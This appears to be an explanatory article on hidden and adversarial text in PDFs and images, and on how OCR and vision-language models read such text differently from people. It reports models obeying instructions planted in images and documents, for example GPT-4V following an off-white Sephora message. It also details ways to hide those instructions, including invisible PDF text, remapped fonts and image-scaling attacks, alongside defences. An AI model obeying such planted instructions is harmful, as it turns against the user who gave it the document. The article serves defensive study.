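# Hidden and adversarial text in images: how people, OCR and vision-language models read the same page differently

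## How people, OCR software and vision-language models read a page

Hidden and adversarial text in images is a computer security problem. It arises because people and software read the same page by different means, so the words a program extracts may differ from the words a person sees. Some programs also act on what they read. The problem matters more now that people routinely give documents to AI systems. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) list summaries, question answering, data extraction and review as common uses of an uploaded PDF, and note that the user usually sees the page but not the text the model received.

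OCR (optical character recognition) software turns the letters in an image into a string of characters. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can transcribe a page much as OCR software does, but it can also summarise the page, answer questions about it, or follow an instruction written on it.

In October 2023, Riley Goodside, an early user of GPT-4V (the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images), uploaded what looked like an empty white square and asked the model to read it. GPT-4V replied that it didn't know, and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora was holding a 10% off sale. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) explained that the square contained an instruction to give exactly this reply, written in off-white letters on white. In a post reproduced by DailyAI, Goodside had presented the picture as an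 unobtrusive web background.

The exchange shows two separate failures. The letters contrasted too little with their background for people to see them, though a program could still detect them. The model then treated a sentence it had read in an image as an instruction. This evidence is a single screenshot from a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, with no count of attempts, so it doesn't show how often the models of 2026 fail in this way.

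### One invoice, four routes

Suppose a supplier e-mails a company a one-page invoice as a PDF. Near the top, the labels (invoice number, due date, amount due) are on the left and their values are on the right. Below them are a table of goods, the bank details, and, at the foot of the page, the payment terms in small type. Someone has stamped the page. A clerk in accounts wants to know how much to pay and into which account.

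Liu and Ming give two conditions for comparing what a program extracts from a document with what a person sees in it. *V(D)* is the set of claims that a person can see in a document *D*, and *Xₑ(D)* is the set of claims in the text that a program *e* extracts from it. The extraction is sound if *Xₑ(D)* contains no material claim that is missing from *V(D)* or contradicts it. It is complete if it leaves out nothing in *V(D)* whose absence would change the result of the task. A claim is material if the answer depends on it, so the account number is material but the supplier's slogan isn't. Liu and Ming wrote these conditions for PDF software, but both apply to any way of reading a page.

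The clerk's eyesight is the reference, but it is imperfect. People miss text that is too faint or too small, and they skip much that is legible, since few read payment terms to the end. They also tend to see what they expect, so they may take a familiar supplier's name with one letter changed for the usual name. *V(D)* is therefore what someone could see by looking normally, which is more than most people will notice. The clerk also understands, as software may not, that the terms are the supplier's claims and that a sentence in the footer cannot approve the supplier's payment.

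**The text layer.** Many PDFs contain text that software can extract without processing an image of the page. The file stores character codes and commands that position them. To draw the page, a viewer looks up each code in the font and paints the corresponding shape. To extract text, a program looks up the same code in a different table, which gives a character in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's letters. If that table is missing, the program tries the font's names for its shapes, then the raw code, though the details vary between programs. The PDF standard does not require the painted and extracted letters to match. Their separation has legitimate uses in search, copying and accessibility, and it predates language models by decades.

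Extraction can therefore add words that the page never displays. As *PhantomLint* (2025) notes, text can be selectable in a PDF viewer but invisible on the page. Extraction can also scramble the order. In one of Liu and Ming's examples, a person reads a two-column grid row by row, A B C D E F, but the file stores the left column first, so the extractor returns A C E B D F. On the invoice, this would put three labels in a row and then three values, leaving the reader to guess which number is the amount due. If the stamp is a picture, extraction omits it. If the supplier printed the invoice and then scanned it, there may be no text layer to extract.

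An OCR engine works from the page image, the pixels produced by drawing, photographing or scanning the page. A traditional engine first finds the regions that contain text, then recognises the characters in each region, then puts the pieces in reading order. Ordering is difficult because word positions alone don't settle the order on a page with columns, headers and marginal notes. The pipeline in *Interfaze* (2026), designed for receipts and forms among other things, gets word positions from its detector and uses a small language model to propose local corrections where the geometry is inconsistent.

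*OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes how a missed region or a wrong layout label affects every later step, with little chance of a global correction afterwards. If the detector skips the small type at the foot of the invoice, the payment terms will be missing from the output, however good the recogniser is. If the recogniser takes a 1 for a 7 in the account number, the wrong digit looks as plausible in the output as the right one. An engine of this kind cannot read characters that exist only in the text layer, but it may pick up off-white letters, because they are in the pixels.

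**The vision-language model.** This route also begins with the page image, but the image is often resized first. Anthropic's Claude models divide an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Each patch counts as one visual token, the unit in which the model takes in a picture. An image of width *w* and height *h* therefore uses ⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ tokens, with each division rounded up. Suppose the clerk prints the invoice and scans it at 130 dots per inch, which gives 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, or 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. Anthropic uses a page of this size as a worked example. Its standard tier has a limit of 1,568 tokens, so the system shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels before the model receives it, which removes about a quarter of the pixels. Eight-point type drops from roughly 14 pixels to 12. The invoice total will still be legible, but a footnote that was already blurred could become unreadable.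 Models on the high-resolution tier, which has a limit of 4,784 tokens, would receive the same scan at full size.

Shrinking an image is a form of resampling, which means computing a new grid of pixels from an old one. How much an image is shrunk depends on the company and sometimes on a single setting. Google's developer guide *Document understanding* gives a maximum of 3,072 by 3,072 pixels per page. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image on GPT-5.6. The image comes to 35,344 patches, or pieces, at original detail, which is more than the system accepts, and 2,500 at the next setting down, about one-fourteenth as many.

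After the image is cut into patches, a neural network called the vision encoder turns them into lists of numbers. A second component, the projector, converts these into the form the language model uses to represent words, and the language model writes its answer from them and the user's question. The system never has to spell out the characters on the page. When low resolution or an unfamiliar layout makes the visual evidence weak, the model may rely on what such pages usually contain. Li and colleagues cite evaluations that found invented text, invented table rows and omissions. On an invoice, the model could add a plausible but false line of goods.

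They also report that olmOCR 2, a model for transcribing documents, produced text for blank pages after a software bug had kept such pages out of its training data. When the developers fixed the bug and retrained the model, its benchmark scores did not change, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

A single upload often takes two of these routes at once. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes converting each page into an image and supplying the extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for PDFs, but says the model gets only the text of a Word file. Google also gives its Gemini 3 models the text embedded in PDFs. If the picture and text disagree, the model receives both versions, but the clerk sees only one. The route can also change without notice. Liu and Ming found that in one commercial chat product, content from the text layer was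 absent for short PDFs but present for longer ones.

### Why a correct transcript is still a different input

Even when an OCR engine transcribes every word of the invoice correctly, a plain transcript leaves out type size, colour and position. A pale line at the foot of the page reaches the language model in the same characters as the total, and Goodside's sentence would no longer differ in colour from the rest of the text. The transcript also reaches the model as text tokens, just as the user's question does, and only labels or punctuation mark where the supplier's words end and the user's begin.

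Vision-language models process text in images and ordinary text with partly different components. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, studied attention heads, small components that select which parts of the input to draw on. They compared the heads that retrieve words from image patches with those that copy words from ordinary text. Heads that did both made up about 35% of the two groups combined in Qwen2-VL-7B and 13% in InternVL2-8B.

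A model can respond very differently to the same page depending on whether it receives an image or an OCR transcript. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted commands in documents and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, as page images and as OCR transcripts of those images. The model carried out 1.1% of the commands from the images and 41.8% from the transcripts. Misread words don't explain the gap, since correcting the OCR errors inside the commands didn't change how often the model obeyed by more than noise could account for. These results cover one model and two kinds of command, and other combinations give quite different numbers.

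### Three mismatches

Most of the evidence on this subject concerns one of three mismatches between a person's reading and a program's.

Hidden text here means text that software can recover but a person looking normally at the page does not notice. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, focuses on this case. Liu and Ming add a variant in which every word on the page is visible but the extractor returns different words. A filter that searches for invisible letters does not catch this variant because there are none.

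People may read text that software misses, such as a stamp outside the text layer or a footnote blurred by resizing. Software can also struggle with decorative lettering. Li and colleagues report that a specialised recogniser did substantially better than the vision-language models they compared it with on a benchmark of artistic typography. These failures can happen without an attacker, but someone could exploit them by putting a costly condition where a clerk will see it and an automated check won't.

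The mismatch is hardest to repair when a person and the model both read the words correctly but the model gives them a different meaning or authority. Willison shows an image by Meet Patel with an instruction in plain black letters on white to stop describing the picture and say hello. When the user asked GPT-4V for a description, it just said hello. Making Goodside's letters darker would have alerted a person, but Patel's image suggests that the model would have obeyed them anyway.

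### Attacks, and how researchers count them

The invoice is untrusted content, meaning third-party material that a model should use as information but not follow as instructions. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction that someone plants in such content so that a model reading it obeys them instead of the user. For example, a supplier adds a line telling AI systems to report the invoice as already approved, and the clerk's assistant does so.

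A *typographic attack* places legible words in an image to change what a model says about it. For example, a "laptop" label on a box of paper in a photograph of the delivery can lead the model to list a laptop among the goods. The words don't have to be an instruction, but the model must give them more weight than the rest of the picture.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, computed change to pixels that alters a model's output while the image looks nearly the same to a person. For example, changing the pixels around the total could make the model report 7,000 when the clerk sees 1,000.

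*Attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted. If a planted line makes the assistant report approval for 30 invoices out of 200, the rate is 15%. Studies define trials and successes differently, so their rates are rarely directly comparable. In their headline count, for instance, Liu and Ming count a service as exposed to a technique if it worked at least once in ten calls. They also report how many of the ten calls succeeded, but ten calls are too few for a precise estimate. Even with eight successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%.

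### Reading an instruction and following it

A low success rate can mean that the model failed to read the hidden text, or that it read the text but did not follow it. If GPT-4V had described Goodside's square as blank, either explanation would have been possible. Its mention of Sephora showed that it had read the sentence, because that word could hardly have come from anywhere else.

Liu and colleagues tested the two abilities separately by asking models to transcribe a planted command in one run and to answer an ordinary question about the document in another. Given page images, GPT-5-nano transcribed more than half of the commands to append a marker or reformat the answer but carried out none of them. A model can also fail to transcribe a command it has read. When Qwen received documents as text and was asked to copy out planted commands for replacing the answer, it executed the command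 instead of copying it in 89 of 90 cases.

Whether the model followed a command in the document also depended on what the user had authorised. The researchers kept the pages the same and changed only whether the user prohibited or permitted the requested operation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seldom carried out the commands in page images when the user had prohibited the operation, and carried out all of them when the user had permitted it.

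## How text is hidden from people but still reaches software

Document formats let a file store words that it never displays, or displays too faintly for people to notice. An image can also hide words that become readable only when software shrinks it before passing it to a model.

### White text and off-white text

The commands that position text in a PDF also set its font, size, colour and rendering mode. The rendering mode determines whether the viewer fills in the letters, outlines them or leaves them undrawn. Changing a single setting can hide a sentence. *CrackedPDFs* points out that extraction usually discards these settings, so a filter working on extracted text may not have the evidence that the sentence was invisible.

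According to *PhantomLint*, the most common method is to give text the same colour as its background. Suppose the supplier adds a line in pure white to the white margin of the invoice. The viewer paints white pixels over white pixels, even at the smoothed edges of the letters, so no OCR engine or vision-language model can recover the line from the page image. The line is still in the text layer, and the clerk could find it by copying everything on the page into a text editor.

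Off-white text differs slightly from a white page, and the difference can be measured with the contrast formula in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard for legible web pages. The contrast ratio is (*L*₁ + 0.05)/(*L*₂ + 0.05), where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the luminances of the lighter and darker colours, from 0 for black to 1 for white. For all but the darkest greys, the luminance of grey level *v* (0 to 255) is (*v*/255 + 0.055)/1.055 raised to the power 2.4. Level 250 has a luminance of about 0.956, so its contrast with white is 1.05/1.006, or about 1.04 to 1. The guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text, which on a white page means grey level 118 or darker.

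To software, brightness levels 250 and 255 are different numbers. *PhantomLint* reports that Tesseract, an open-source OCR engine, could read letters at level 254 on white, a contrast of about 1.01 to 1. It may not read them on every page, because OCR engines often begin by converting an image to pure black and white, turning every pixel darker than some threshold black. If a crop contains only levels 254 and 255, the threshold has to fall between them, and the faint letters turn black. On a full page of ordinary black text, a single threshold would probably fall much lower, and the faint letters would turn white like the background. Printing the page or saving it as a JPEG could also erase a difference of one level.

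The same idea works in photographs, where the background is rarely a single colour. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang (2026) automatically chose a region of a picture, then fitted an instruction's size and colour to it. Their best configuration changed the model's output in up to 64% of attempts while staying within limits meant to make the text hard to notice. The model may also have read the text in some attempts where it did not follow the instruction.

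### Other ways to keep text off the page

A PDF can contain text without drawing it, which the standard calls text rendering mode 3, or draw the text with zero opacity. Either way, the characters are in the text layer but don't appear in the page image. Software that makes scanned documents searchable also uses mode 3 to add a transcript to each scanned page, so invisible text alone isn't evidence of an attack.

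Tiny type is less clear-cut because the result depends on the resolution at which the software renders the page. Half-point letters are less than one pixel high at 130 dots per inch, so at most they look like a thin grey line. At 1,200 dots per inch they would be about eight pixels high, and an OCR engine might read some of them.

A file can also hide a sentence under a logo or a white rectangle. Redactions fail in the same way when someone draws a black box over a name but leaves the name in the text layer. Clipping, which restricts drawing to a chosen region, hides text completely if the region has no area.

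Text can also lie outside the visible page. A PDF page has a MediaBox, which is the full sheet, and may have a smaller CropBox, which is the part that viewers normally display. Text placed between the two is invisible on screen. Text can even lie outside the MediaBox. *PhantomLint* reports that pdftotext, a common extraction tool, ignores text there but that ChatGPT could recover it in 2025. PDFs can also have layers, which let a designer switch groups of objects on and off. In the same paper, pdftotext skipped text in a layer that was off, but ChatGPT recovered it. A company that checks uploads with one program can't assume that a chat service will extract the same text.

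Most of these techniques have close counterparts on web pages. A style rule can stop a paragraph from displaying, make it transparent or move it thousands of pixels left of the window, but the words stay in the page's source.

### Fonts and reading order

Fonts can make a page display one word while the file stores another. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) did this by rearranging the shapes inside a font. If the font draws a *d* for every stored *c*, an *o* for every *a* and a *g* for every *t*, the file can store "cat" while the page displays "dog". A single font draws a given character the same way every time, so some words need more than one font. Storing "noon" and displaying "data" takes at least two, because the first *o* must appear as *a* and the second as *t*. For documents masked from beginning to end, the researchers made about 84 fonts, one for each shape they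 needed.

The researchers aimed the technique at three kinds of service that extracted stored text and ignored its font. They rebuilt the kind of system that assigns papers to reviewers at academic conferences, using 114 reviewers and 2,094 papers by those reviewers, then masked words in 100 other papers to steer them towards chosen reviewers. They also masked ten published papers to get a similarity score of 5 to 15% from Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, since a score of zero would have looked suspicious. For search engines, they submitted five papers with gibberish as the stored text. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo indexed the gibberish, though Yahoo's spam detection caught it at first. The attack failed on Google.

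Markwood and colleagues explain that the services avoided OCR, which would have read the displayed words, because of the processing it takes. To reduce that processing, the researchers drew each character that a document uses in each font, ran OCR on those drawings, and compared the results with the stored characters. OCR then had to read 100 to 2,000 characters instead of the 50,000 to 75,000 in a whole paper. The comparison needed a list of lookalikes, because OCR may read the Icelandic letter *þ* as a *p* and cause a false alarm.

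The weakness seen in services in 2017 persists. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested remapped fonts on six platforms and found that most systems relying on PDF text extraction got the wrong words, while those using OCR got the displayed words. A font can also draw every character as a blank, which makes the text invisible, so OCR finds nothing.

A misleading storage order can pair a label with the wrong value, as well as scramble a page like the two-column grid in the previous section. Suppose the invoice displays "Deposit" beside 1,000 and "Amount due" beside 7,000, but the file stores "Amount due", "1,000", "Deposit", "7,000". An extractor that returns text in stored order gives the clerk's assistant the wrong amount due, even though every word and number is visible on the page. An extractor that sorts text by position would pair them correctly.

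The table shows what each route receives from a page with a white background. The page-image column also applies to a vision-language model that receives only the image.

| How the text is hidden | Text layer | Page image | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White letters on white | Contains the text | No trace | Finds nothing |
| Off-white letters on white | Contains the text | Faint trace | Sometimes reads it |
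| Tiny type | Contains the text | A thin line or nothing at normal size | Needs a much larger drawing of the page |
| Undrawn or zero-opacity letters | Contains the text | No trace | Finds nothing |
| Text under an opaque image | Contains the text | No trace | Finds nothing |
| Text clipped to a region of no area | Contains the text | No trace | Finds nothing |
| Text outside the visible page | Depends on the extractor | No trace | Finds nothing |
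| Text in a layer that is off | Depends on the extractor | No trace | Finds nothing |
| Font with rearranged shapes | Contains the stored words | Contains the displayed words | Reads the displayed words |
| Misleading storage order | Right words, possibly in the wrong order | Displayed layout | Usually the displayed order, with errors on complex pages |

### How shrinking an image can change its content

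Resizing can hide text even if a system never uses the text layer. Take a row of eight pixels, with 0 for black and 255 for white:

0, 255, 255, 255, 0, 255, 255, 255

Suppose software shrinks a row of eight pixels to two, and the row is one black pixel (0) followed by three white ones (255), repeated once. If the software keeps every fourth pixel, starting with the first, it gets two black pixels. If it averages each group of four, it gets two light grey pixels with a value of about 191. Only the grey reflects that the row is three-quarters white.

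Engineers call this kind of error *aliasing*. Under the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, capturing a repeating pattern takes at least two samples per repetition of its finest detail. The pattern in the toy row repeats every four pixels, so one sample every four pixels is too few. Those samples are identical to the ones an all-black row would produce.

Most resampling methods try to reduce aliasing by combining several neighbouring pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, describe the calculation for a single row. If *n* source pixels become *n*′ output pixels, the scaling ratio is *β* = *n*/*n*′. The software places a window at position *pβ* in the source for each output pixel *p*, and computes

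*d*(*p*) = Σ *w*(*pβ* − *u*) · *s*(*u*),

where *s*(*u*) is the source pixel at position *u*, and *w* is a set of weights called the kernel. The width of the kernel, *σ*, is the number of source pixels the window covers.

Nearest-neighbour resampling has a width of 1 and copies a single pixel. Bilinear resampling, in its basic form, has a width of 2 and weights that fall linearly with distance. Bicubic resampling has a width of 4 and weights that follow a curve. In two dimensions, these methods use up to 1, 4 and 16 source pixels for each output pixel. If the image shrinks eightfold in each direction, each output pixel covers 64 source pixels, so even bicubic resampling leaves at least three-quarters of them unused.

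A resampling method can also include a pixel in its calculation but give it almost no weight. Some software places each sampling point in the middle of its group, which in the toy row is between the second and third pixels and between the sixth and seventh. Bilinear resampling then averages two white pixels and returns 255, 255. A common version of bicubic gives the four pixels in each group weights of about −0.09, 0.59, 0.59 and −0.09. Because the black pixel's weight is negative, the sum comes out slightly above the maximum, and the software reduces it to 255. The same row therefore becomes black, white or light grey depending on the method.

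*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a 2025 account by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that imaging libraries differ in alignment and smoothing even when they implement a scaling method of the same name. An attacker therefore has to work out which implementation a system uses before deciding which pixels to change.

### Image-scaling attacks

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) used aliasing as an attack. They made a 672 by 224 pixel image that looked like a sheep. When Caffe, a software framework for neural networks, shrank it to the 224 by 224 pixels that an image classifier expected, it became a picture of a wolf, and the classifier labelled it "White Wolf". Baidu's online classifier labelled another of their sheep images "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

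The attack also worked on services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun and Tencent. The researchers didn't know at first how those services resized images, but they could find out by trial and error because few methods and input sizes are in common use. They confirmed that nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resampling were vulnerable in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They did not test area resampling, which averages blocks of pixels, or Lanczos, which uses a wider kernel than bicubic, because both were more complex and rarely used.

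An adversarial perturbation exploits the way a particular model responds to pixels. An image-scaling attack instead exploits the resizing software, which turns the original image into a different picture, such as one of a wolf. The classifier labels the resized picture correctly, so training a better classifier doesn't prevent the attack.

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters an innocent source image so that it looks the same at full size but shrinks to a chosen target. If *S* is the source, *T* the target and Δ the change to the pixels, the attacker looks for the smallest Δ for which scale(*S* + Δ) differs from *T* by no more than a small tolerance at any pixel. Quiring and colleagues explain that this is easy to do unnoticed if the resized image depends on a few scattered pixels, because the attacker can change those and leave the rest alone.

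For an image that shrinks by the same ratio in both directions, the share *r* of source pixels that affect the result is at most

*r* ≤ (*σ*/*β*)².

The attack therefore needs a scaling ratio well above the kernel width. In the researchers' example with a ratio of 4, a kernel of width 1 used one-sixteenth of the pixels, and a hidden cat was invisible at full size. At width 2, the kernel used a quarter of the pixels and the cat showed through. At width 4, it used every pixel and the attack failed.

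The researchers then read the source code of three popular imaging libraries to find their kernel widths. The last column below shows the formula's results for an eightfold reduction with the widths used by OpenCV and TensorFlow.

| Method | Width in OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 | Width in Pillow 6.0 | Largest share of pixels used by OpenCV or TensorFlow at *β* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1.6% |
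| Bilinear | 2 | 2*β* | 6.3% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4*β* | 25% |
| Lanczos | 8 (OpenCV only) | 6*β* | 100%, with little weight on many |
| Area | *β* | *β* | 100% |

In a study with 36 participants, people failed to notice most of the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow when the scaling ratio exceeded 5. They always noticed the attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. Pillow widens the kernels these methods use as the image shrinks, so an attacker has to change far more of the picture.

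These ratios help show which documents are at risk. The scanned invoice in the previous section shrank from 1,520 to 1,307 pixels in height, a ratio of 1.16. Even a fixed bilinear kernel covers every pixel at that ratio, which leaves almost no room for a hidden image. OpenAI's example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image shrinks much more, from 188 patches on each side to 50, a ratio of about 3.8. At that ratio, nearest-neighbour resampling would use 7% of the pixels and fixed bilinear 28%. That doesn't make OpenAI's system vulnerable, since a kernel that widens with the ratio would still use every pixel.

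### Resampling methods that prevent the attack

Area resampling gives every pixel in a block the same weight. To turn a white block of 4 by 4 pixels black in the small image, an attacker has to blacken all 16. Blackening one pixel only lowers the block's average from 255 to about 239. Quiring and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on area resampling. The first spread small changes across each block, and the second changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target image after resizing, but the target was also visible at full size in every case. The second attack altered about half the pixels in most images, and never fewer than 28%. Choosing a source image that already resembled the target didn't solve the attacker's problem.

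Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods also resisted attack. The researchers designed an attack that concentrated its changes on a few pixels and tried it on 120 pairs of images for each method. It never produced the target with bilinear resampling and did so once with bicubic, in an image with obvious traces of the target. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method, the default in the version they tested, lacks this protection.

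Both remedies can leave a faint residue of the attack in the small image, sometimes enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. The researchers therefore designed a filter that repairs the source before resizing. It finds the pixels that the resampling method will use and replaces each with the median of the nearby pixels that the method will not use. In the toy row, the two black pixels would become white. The filter stopped every standard attack and restored the original label in at least 99.6% of cases. An adaptive attacker could get past it only by changing around 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, which visibly damaged the picture. The filter can be slow, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the scaling ratio.

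The evidence for this defence is unusually strong because it includes an explanation of the attack as well as tests. It applies to attacks that work through neglected pixels, and the tests used image classifiers, which only have to recognise an object.

### Tests on vision-language models

Shrinking an image for a vision-language model can reveal an instruction, as Trail of Bits demonstrated on several commercial products. There are fewer controlled experiments, and their quality varies widely.

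Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Using 20 images, they report 87 successes in 100 trials with one search method and 91 with another, though their abstract gives a rate of 84.5%. Their rate of unintended answers is identical to their success rate, so it isn't clear whether the model read hidden words or just responded differently to a noisy picture. They also found that the attack transferred almost completely between nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resampling, which would be odd for an attack based on aliasing, because these methods depend on different pixels. They base their claim that the changes are imperceptible on a numerical measure of distance and didn't ask anyone to look at the images.

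Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested whether shrinking an image can lead a model to report text hidden in it. They used an image generator to blend letter shapes into busy textures such as woven cloth, leaves and reptile scales. They made 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels and fixed the set before showing it to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. Each model described every image at full size and again after shrinking. An attack counted as successful only if the hidden instruction appeared in the model's second description but not its first.

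Every picture started at 512 pixels. The average success rate was 58.75% when pictures were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The high rate therefore comes from an eightfold reduction to a very small image, and the scanned invoice was reduced far less. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a much larger picture shrank by the same ratio and stayed large enough to hold a page of text.

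Area resampling didn't prevent this attack. In a separate test on 100 images with a smaller Qwen model, the success rate was 68% without it and 67% with it. The likely reason is that the letters are in the averages themselves. Consider another row of pixels:

100, 200, 100, 200, 60, 160, 60, 160

At full size, the jumps of 100 levels between neighbouring pixels make it harder to notice that the right half is 40 levels darker. Averaging each group of four pixels gives 150 and 110, which removes the texture and keeps the difference between the halves. Area resampling protects against an attacker who controls a few heavily weighted pixels, but here correct averaging reveals a pattern that was already in the full-size image.

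It is unclear whether people would miss that pattern. Zhao and colleagues measured what the models failed to read at full size, and they explicitly do not claim that the text is invisible to people. Someone who squints or steps back from the screen might well see the letters, because blurring removes fine texture much as shrinking does.

Models also rarely acted on the text they read. When the researchers put the images on web pages and let models operate the browser, Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases, compared with 37% for the baseline, and GPT-4o reported it in 30%, compared with 13%. Each model took an action that served the attacker in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for the baseline.

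Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads rather than shrink them or rely on finding the safest resampling method. If a system has to shrink an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version that the model receives. This preview might also help with textured images like those of Zhao and colleagues, since letters that a model can read at 64 pixels are probably legible to a person at that size too. Neither source tested whether users would look at the preview.

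## Experiments on which text models can read

Decoy Font, a typeface released in July 2026, draws two different letters in the same place. One is a thin, sharp outline and the other is soft shading that spreads across and beyond the outline. People can read both messages, but software is supposed to read only the outlined one.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces DecoyBench, a set of 300 images made with the font. Each image combines two English phrases with the same number of words and letters, such as "SORRY ROBOT" in outline and "HAPPY HUMAN" in shading. Ten people and six closed models transcribed the images at 512 by 512 pixels and at 64 by 64. The models were from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 and 3.6, and Claude 4.5 and 5 generations, but none was its company's largest. A phrase counted as read only if every letter was right.

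| Reader | Outlined text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 pixels | Outlined text, 64 pixels | Shaded text, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models, asked to transcribe | 80.3–98.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |
| Models, told how to look | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 95.0–100% |

For the last row, the prompt said that there were two texts, described how each was drawn, and told the model to ignore the outlines as if the image were blurred. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned 1.99 phrases per image, up from 1.09, but never got a shaded phrase right. Most answers had no connection with the shaded words, and some had a few correct letters with plausible ones filling the gaps. The two Claude models nearly always returned only the outlined phrase.

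The participants had unlimited time and could view the images from any distance. They saw the images at both sizes, and the researchers don't report the order. Anyone who saw the small version first would already have known the shaded phrase.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 1/4 cycle per pixel, and stripes that repeat every 64 pixels have a frequency of 1/64. Any picture is a sum of such stripes at different frequencies and angles. Thin outlines depend on high frequencies, and soft shading consists mostly of low ones.

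A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If *σ* is the width of the blur in pixels, it multiplies the strength of stripes with frequency *f* by

exp(−2π²*σ*²*f*²).

With *σ* = 2, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1% of their strength, while those that repeat every 64 pixels keep 98%. Blurring, like squinting, can therefore erase the outlines and leave the shading almost unchanged.

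Shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels also removes the outlines, because the smaller image cannot show stripes that repeat more often than every 16 original pixels. Unlike blurring, shrinking reduces a shape 64 pixels wide to 8 pixels, so the broad, soft letters become small, crisp ones that look more like ordinary print.

İncidelen and colleagues suggest that models favour fine detail when an image contains both fine and coarse text. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they never showed the models the shaded text without the outlines. If models also missed the shaded text on its own at 512 pixels, competition from the outlines couldn't be the whole explanation. The study used only English phrases in one style of one font. It also tested only two image sizes, so it doesn't show whether a model could read both layers at a size in between.

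### Text hidden in illusions

An image generator can arrange the trees and shadows of a landscape so that together they form a word or an object. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 such pictures, half with hidden words and half with hidden objects. They asked 11 models what the pictures contained, and none identified more than 5.36% of either. Telling the models to zoom or adjust the contrast made no difference. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 32–128 pixels, the models scored 91–100%.

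A later test of the hidden words produced much lower scores. In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the same pictures to one-eighth of their size. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 33.9% of the words, Claude Opus 5 read 19.6% and GPT-6 Astra read 12.5%. Two people, who were allowed to squint, read an average of only 35.7%. Many of the pictures may therefore be hard for anyone to read.

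The two teams used different models and prompts, which may account for some of the gap. *SemVink* may also have scored more generously. When a model failed the open question, the researchers asked a second one that named the hidden word, and they don't make clear whether correct answers to it counted towards the scores for the shrunken images. Confirming that a picture contains "POLO" is easier than finding the word unprompted.

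*SMSP* (2026) reports that people read characters hidden in textures almost perfectly, while the accuracy of six models fell by more than 65% compared with plain white backgrounds. The models' results also depended on character size.

Spammers already use pictures like these to get past automated moderation. *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) gives the example of a forest scene that a model classifies as safe although its trees spell "KILL ALL". Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 images from a working moderation system, mostly profile photos with web addresses, contact details or slogans worked into them. They scored each transcription from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the correct text. Six people scored 98.6. The table gives the models' scores on the original images and on two smaller versions.

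| Model | Original | One-eighth size | 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Shrinking helped the Qwen and Gemini models a great deal but did not help GPT-6 Astra, and at 40 pixels it halved Claude's score. The correct transcriptions also include any visible text, so even the low scores in the first column may overstate how much hidden text the models read.

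Further experiments with Qwen3.5-9B tested why shrinking the images helps. Blurring them at full size, which leaves the number of visual tokens unchanged, raised the score by 5 to 14 points. Cutting the number of tokens to 64 gave a score of 29.2, and adding a stronger blur at the same token count raised it to 67.0. Raising the contrast without removing any texture didn't help. These results point to fine texture as a major cause of the failure. The number of tokens may matter too, but the experiments couldn't isolate its effect, because reducing the tokens also removes some fine detail.

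### Training models to read hidden patterns

In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B in two stages to read hidden text in the original image. Shrinking every upload would be a poor remedy because it would also erase small print.

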